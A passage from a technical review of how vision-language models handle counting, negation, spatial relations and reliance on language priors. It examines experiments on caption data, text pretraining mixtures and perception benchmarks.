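Kamath and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a model on captions collected this way, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples instead. Of these, 39% involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data. The two fine-tuned models differed by about 19 of the 507 images. The experiment supports adding counting data, but it doesn't test the captions themselves, because the added examples were questions from an existing counting dataset. Those questions were balanced across the numbers from two to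 ten, whereas the crowdworkers mostly counted to two.

### Adding negation to captions

A larger experiment on negation changed the training text but not the images. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) started from about 10 million image-text pairs in CC12M. A language model listed the objects in each caption and proposed plausible but absent ones, and an object detector checked both lists against the image. The language model then wrote three new captions per image that mentioned something missing from the image.

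They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on either the original or the new captions, using the same contrastive loss. A third version was also trained to choose the right caption from four similar ones. The retrieval columns give the percentage of COCO searches that returned the right photograph in the top five results. The last column covers a test in which the model chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny.

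| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary searches | Searches with negation | Choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation and multiple-choice training | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on CC12M with the new captions improved searches with negation by 9.8 points, but the control, fine-tuned with the original captions, also gained 6.5. Choosing a caption is a better test. Further training on ordinary captions lowered that score, while training on captions with negation raised it to 12.6 points above the control. The multiple-choice version scored highest, but its training task closely resembled the test.

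Even 54.4% is low for a choice among four. The remedy is also hard to combine with contrastive training, which treats only one image in a batch as correct for each caption, even though "a beach with no people" may fit many of them. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises this objection and finds that some models collapse after fine-tuning on synthetic negation, returning images unrelated to the query. *Know-Thy-Not* also cites a theoretical argument that no CLIP-like embedding space can represent both basic content and negation. If that is right, there is a limit to how much better captions can help CLIP.

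### Checking the forecast against newer models

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that scaling laws are technically a hypothesis and could fail at much larger scales. Newer models now score far above the fitted lines, most clearly on spatial relations. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), GPT-5 scored 99.5% on What'sUp and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 99.4%. GPT-4o scored only 72.8% in the same paper, so the test set-up evidently differed, but the newer models' scores are high enough to leave little doubt that they beat the fitted lines. Qwen3-VL-4B reached 98.7% with 4 billion parameters, so a very large model isn't necessary. It isn't clear from the scores whether the amount of training data or its content made the difference.

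Models still make errors on harder spatial tests, but apparently for a different reason. *CueClash* (2026) tests relations in three dimensions, where an object's position in the flat image can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 82% and GPT-5.5 78%, with chance at about 50%. When the models received the objects' coordinates as text instead of the image, they scored 96%, 93% and 92%. They can therefore reason about the relations, and most of their remaining difficulty is in working out depth from the image. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) shows a similar unevenness in GPT-6 Astra, which correctly answered 93% of questions about relative position but only 27% of those about distance.

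Recent models count small numbers of objects much more accurately than large ones. On CountBench, *Molmo2* (2026) reports 90.8% for GPT-5 and 96.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested models on other photographs with 2 to 10 objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.4%. With 8 to 80 objects, their scores fell to 51% and 24%. On *HoloCount* (2026), a broader counting benchmark, the best models averaged only about 75% to 77%.

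Kamath and colleagues noticed that models count small groups better and that captions mention small numbers more often. But small groups are also easier to count, for people as well as models. Training on captions that mention large and small numbers equally often would help separate the two explanations.

Vision-language models still handle negation unreliably. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation that made the original answer wrong. On two sets of questions about images, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in 26% and 31% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39% and 43%.

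Both models made the same mistake at least as often on factual questions without images. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 34% of cases on one set of these questions and 49% on another, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 45% and 56%. Missing negation in image captions can't readily explain errors on text alone, so part of current models' trouble with "not" may come from how they process language.

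## Reliance on text in models built on a pretrained language model

Developers build most current vision-language models by attaching a separately pretrained image encoder, often a relative of CLIP, to a language model that learned from text alone. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a typical version of this method. They pretrained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1 trillion tokens of text. They then froze it and the image encoder, and trained a small network called a projector on 2.5 million captioned images. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into ones that the language model can process alongside its word vectors. Finally, they fine-tuned the system on 7 million instructions, most of them about images.

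Each image becomes 576 tokens, so the last two stages contain at most about 5.5 billion image tokens, or half a percent of the number of text tokens. The encoder learned from many more images during its own pretraining, but the language model did not.

Text has an even larger advantage over images in these models than in the vision-and-language BERTs, in both pretrained weights and training data. The loss usually covers only the text of the response, so it doesn't directly reward the model for predicting image content. An image encoder trained on captions also inherits their omissions. Noisy region labels, a possible cause in the earlier models, can't explain any reliance on text here, because these models use no object detector or region labels.

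### When the text suggests the wrong word

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, had models fill in the missing word in captions such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". The text suggests volleyball, but the photograph shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball.

A strong expectation isn't a mistake in itself. With $x$ for the caption and $v$ for the image, Bayes' rule gives

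$$\frac{P(\text{soccer} \mid x, v)}{P(\text{volleyball} \mid x, v)} = \frac{P(\text{soccer} \mid x)}{P(\text{volleyball} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(v \mid \text{soccer}, x)}{P(v \mid \text{volleyball}, x)}$$

If the caption makes volleyball 99 times as likely as soccer, an ideal model should still answer "soccer" when the photograph is more than 99 times as likely under soccer as under volleyball. A clear photograph can easily provide that much evidence. A model is biased towards language if it gives the image less weight than an ideal model would.

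Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the language prior by comparing the word a model chooses without the image, $\hat w$, with the correct word, $w^*$:

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat w \mid x)}{P(\hat w \mid x) + P(w^* \mid x)}$$

A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 against the correct word. The other measure, cross-modal coverage, is the share of relevant visual cues that the caption already states, so the higher it is, the less information the image adds to the caption. For one photograph, annotators picked out five cues: a woman, a baby, the woman holding the baby, a white signed surface and a marker. The caption mentioned four, so coverage was 0.8.

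They tested five models on 2,839 captions and used logistic regression to relate the two scores to the log-odds of a correct completion.

| Model | Coefficient for coverage | Coefficient for language prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.409 | −1.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.209 | −1.910 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.080 (not significant) | −1.609 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.165 | −3.012 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.082 | −3.713 |

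If the scores entered the regression unscaled, going from no coverage to full coverage multiplies Gemma 3 4B's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1.409}$, or about 4. Raising the language prior from 0.5 to 1 multiplies them by $e^{-0.87}$, or about 0.4.

These coefficients are weak evidence that the models neglect the image. When a model's text-only answer is correct, $\hat w$ and $w^*$ are the same word and the language prior is 0.5, normally its minimum. The regressions use the same 2,839 captions for every model, so these presumably include some captions that the model can complete correctly from the text alone. Even a model with no image input would then do worse on captions with a high language prior. It would probably also do better on captions with high coverage, because a fuller caption is easier to complete.

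### Recognising the evidence and using it

A further comparison by Fang and colleagues avoids this problem by using only captions that a model completes wrongly without the image. In some cases the model kept its wrong word after receiving the photograph, and in others it corrected the word. For both groups, they asked yes-or-no questions about the picture:

- **Evidence:** Is soccer being played in the image?
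- **True relationships:** Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball?
- **False relationships:** Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer?

Each cell below gives accuracy when the model kept its wrong word, followed by accuracy when it corrected the word.

| Model | Evidence | True relationships | False relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9%, 98.7% | 87.5%, 94.4% | 16.1%, 59.8% |
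| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1%, 78.2% | 74.4%, 89.4% | 25.6%, 57.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4%, 93.9% | 88.6%, 95.8% | 25.0%, 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8%, 95.4% | 83.8%, 97.5% | 29.7%, 61.1% |

Models that kept the wrong word had usually recognised the soccer game, but they also tended to agree that the women were playing volleyball. This resembles the older models' difficulty in connecting an action with the right person, and it may have as much to do with vision as with language. The low scores in the last column could also come from a general tendency to answer "yes", since that is the only column where "no" is correct. The gap between the two groups is large partly because asking whether the women are playing volleyball nearly repeats the original task.

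Language most clearly overrides vision when a model answers all these questions correctly and still chooses the wrong word. This is uncommon, as the models completed 90% to 98% of captions correctly after answering every question correctly. Among these captions, accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the language prior was at least 0.99. The largest drop, for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B, came from one error in 43 captions below that threshold and ten in 99 at or above it. None of the five drops is statistically significant alone, though accuracy fell for every model.

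Fang and colleagues also collected 500 pairs of captions in which rewording weakened the language prior without changing coverage or the model's answers about the picture. One caption described a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman was "holding up to her ___". Changing this to "holding in front of her ___" lowered the language prior for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". Because the researchers selected the pairs, they show that wording can determine the answer but not how often it does. The new wording may also make a different word more natural, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs don't prove that the language prior was the only cause.

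The study is presented as a mechanistic analysis, but its tests change only captions and questions, not activations inside the model. It also defines the language prior by running the finished vision-language model without the image, after the model has trained on image-text data as well as text. The study therefore documents a symptom and part of its immediate cause, but it can't show whether the expectation of volleyball came from the original text corpus.

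### Familiar objects with one part changed

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses images of altered familiar objects, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. These create a sharper conflict than an ordinary photograph of women playing soccer with a misleading caption. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so the wording doesn't suggest a wrong answer.

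Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would normally be right. The last column of the table covers Moondream-2B and two sizes of Molmo, which were trained to mark the locations of objects.

| Pictures | Alteration | Five general models | Three pointing models |
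|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | An extra leg | 2.1% | 56.4% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% | 15.2% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 50.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi positions | A piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 38.7% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the usual answer | 50.9% | 53.4% |
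| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 6.2% |

The illusion questions inflate the general models' overall average because the answers are yes or no and half of the pictures are unaltered. Without these questions, average accuracy is about 11%.

The grids are a useful control because Vo and colleagues invented them, so the models couldn't have memorised what a particular cell should contain. Accuracy was still low, and 43% of answers matched the surrounding pattern. Some failures on the other pictures may therefore come from poor perception of detail, or from context within the picture. Memory seems to matter most for animals, where 94% of wrong answers gave the normal number of legs.

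Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of expected answers to 35.12%. Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by less than 2 points.

Vo and colleagues examined a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, to find where visual information stops affecting the answer. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. For a comparison without familiar objects, they repeated the test with four or five plain rectangles.

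| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the projector's output | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The full model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The full model answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The model's better result on rectangles, 65.5%, supports this conclusion, but it is still poor given that a classifier could read the number of rectangles from the last layer without error. This model often fails to use visual information even when no memorised knowledge contradicts it. The classifiers had about 5,600 training pictures for this one distinction, so their success shows that the information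 is present but not that the model had learned to use it. The animal classifiers may also have detected traces of editing, because an image generator added the fifth leg.

None of these tests shows whether a model's knowledge came from text or from images. Nearly every photograph of a dog shows an animal with at most four legs, so image-text training would teach the same expectation as text alone. When Vo and colleagues printed the object's name above the picture, accuracy fell to 12.56%, which they take as confirmation that text corpora influence the counting. But the name could just as well trigger associations learned from captioned photographs.

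The pointing models also contain pretrained language models, so their results are evidence that text pretraining doesn't make this failure inevitable. When the two Molmo models marked locations before answering, they counted legs correctly in 83% and 90% of cases, about 40 points above their usual results. They weren't required to point every time, and the pictures where they did may have been easier, but the gains suggest that later training can train a model to use the image.

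Larger open models gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones. The share rose from 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 68% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 59% to 72% between two sizes of Pixtral. But Fang and colleagues found that larger models more often use the image to override a misleading expectation. In their tests, Gemma 3 12B answered all the questions about the picture correctly for 935 captions, compared with 193 for Gemma 3 4B. Both findings can be right, because a larger model may be better at recognising an ordinary scene and also more strongly biased toward the usual number of legs on a dog.

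Vo and colleagues later added two newer models. GPT-5 averaged 31%, scoring 85% on the chess and xiangqi positions but 5% on animals. Grok 4 averaged 18%. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Changing the text and keeping the images

To identify text pretraining as a cause, researchers must vary it while keeping the image training the same. Han and colleagues did this in more than 100 experiments. They trained 16 three-billion-parameter language models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, literature or text about food. They then gave every model the same image encoder and trained it on the same image-text data in the same order.

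The choice of text affected visual ability. Code, mathematics and academic writing led to some of the best scores on a group of tests that includes counting and three-dimensional understanding. So did writing about art and food, which often describes how things look. When Han and colleagues varied the proportions, results kept improving as the share of text involving reasoning rose to about 75% of the corpus. Adding more visual descriptions helped at first but soon made little further difference.

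One hypothesis is that a language model brings a general reasoning ability to visual tasks, whereas perception depends more on the image encoder and later training. Consistent with this, reasoning text produced similar gains on reasoning-heavy tasks with three different encoders, while the trends in perception varied. Removing perception exercises from the instruction data also reduced performance most on general visual questions and on reading text and charts.

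A larger test compared two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. One used the text mixture that had worked best for language in smaller runs. The other used a mixture with more code, mathematics and academic text, which raised the estimated share of reasoning content from 33% to 52%.

| Text mixture | General questions | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centred tasks | All 16 tests |
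|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for language | 46.92 | 28.35 | 21.49 | 46.31 | 37.32 |
| More reasoning content | 49.59 | 29.02 | 23.63 | 46.59 | 38.64 |

Since only the text differed, the comparison is causal evidence that text pretraining affects visual performance. It fits less well with the proposed division between reasoning and perception, because the largest gains were in general questions and in reading text and charts, which Han and colleagues classify as mainly perceptual. The two categories they associate with reasoning gained less than a point each. Every experiment used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much scores vary by chance, and many differences between mixtures in the smaller runs were well below a point.

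These experiments measured accuracy, not reliance on text. Han and colleagues report that models can "hack" visual tasks with language, so some of the improvement may come from better guesses. They didn't test models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, or test whether text teaches biased visual associations, such as a link between an occupation and a gender. Their results show that text pretraining is a cause of visual ability, but not whether it causes the errors that Fang and Vo found.

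In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) use "bias" to mean a starting point that helps a network learn. They gave the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B a new input layer for image patches and trained them to classify images. They compared each with a copy that started from random weights.

| Model | Starting weights | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Random | 58.0% | 66.5% |
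| GPT-2 | Language model | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Language model | 64.7% | 67.7% |

The same advantage appeared when GPT-2 served as the image encoder in LLaVA-style models. With Vicuna-7B as the language model, accuracy on GQA was 41.2% when the encoder started from GPT-2's language weights and 38.6% when it started from random weights.

These comparisons show that language pretraining caused the gains, but knowledge of language may not be the reason, because weights that have already learned one task may be easier to train on another. Language pretraining is also a poor substitute for learning from images. Luo and Shen adapted GPT-2 to images by training it to predict random labels, which teach no real categories. They then froze it and trained only a classifier on its output. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 33.4%, compared with 62.2% for DINO,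 a model pretrained on images, although DINO had a different architecture and training recipe.

Fang and colleagues point out that the language prior that misleads a model about the beach scene is also a source of its general knowledge, so suppressing the prior to reduce reliance on text could remove that knowledge along with the error.

### Visual perception in the strongest models

The strongest models now answer most simple visual questions correctly, but they are not completely consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, 316 of them with images. They chose starting questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once, and wrote three close variants of each. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. People working without tools answered 90.8%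 of the starting questions correctly.

Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a starting question and its three variants right on four tries each. The top five averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the time. Since 85.8% is much higher, errors must cluster on particular questions, as one would expect from specific weaknesses.

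Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Images appeared in 58% of the prompts, so a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to produce an error as one without.

The benchmark compares finished models without varying their pretraining, so this result does not show whether pretraining caused the errors. The errors also may not involve reliance on text. For example, one prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A language prior would hardly favour any particular answer, so a mistake is more likely to come from vision.

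Other tests from November 2026 give mixed evidence on how widely models share such weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 perceptual abilities. The eight models tested before it all failed the same 16% of items in all three runs, including 62% of the counting items. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine local cues into a whole. People averaged 66% on a sample of its items. No model's median score across the 12 task types was above 8.2%, although the best model beat people on one type.

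Shared failures are much rarer in *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models on visual questions. It includes 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven strong models also answered 261 of these correctly, and nine or more models failed on only two. If language-first training caused most errors on easy questions, one would expect the models to have more failures in common.
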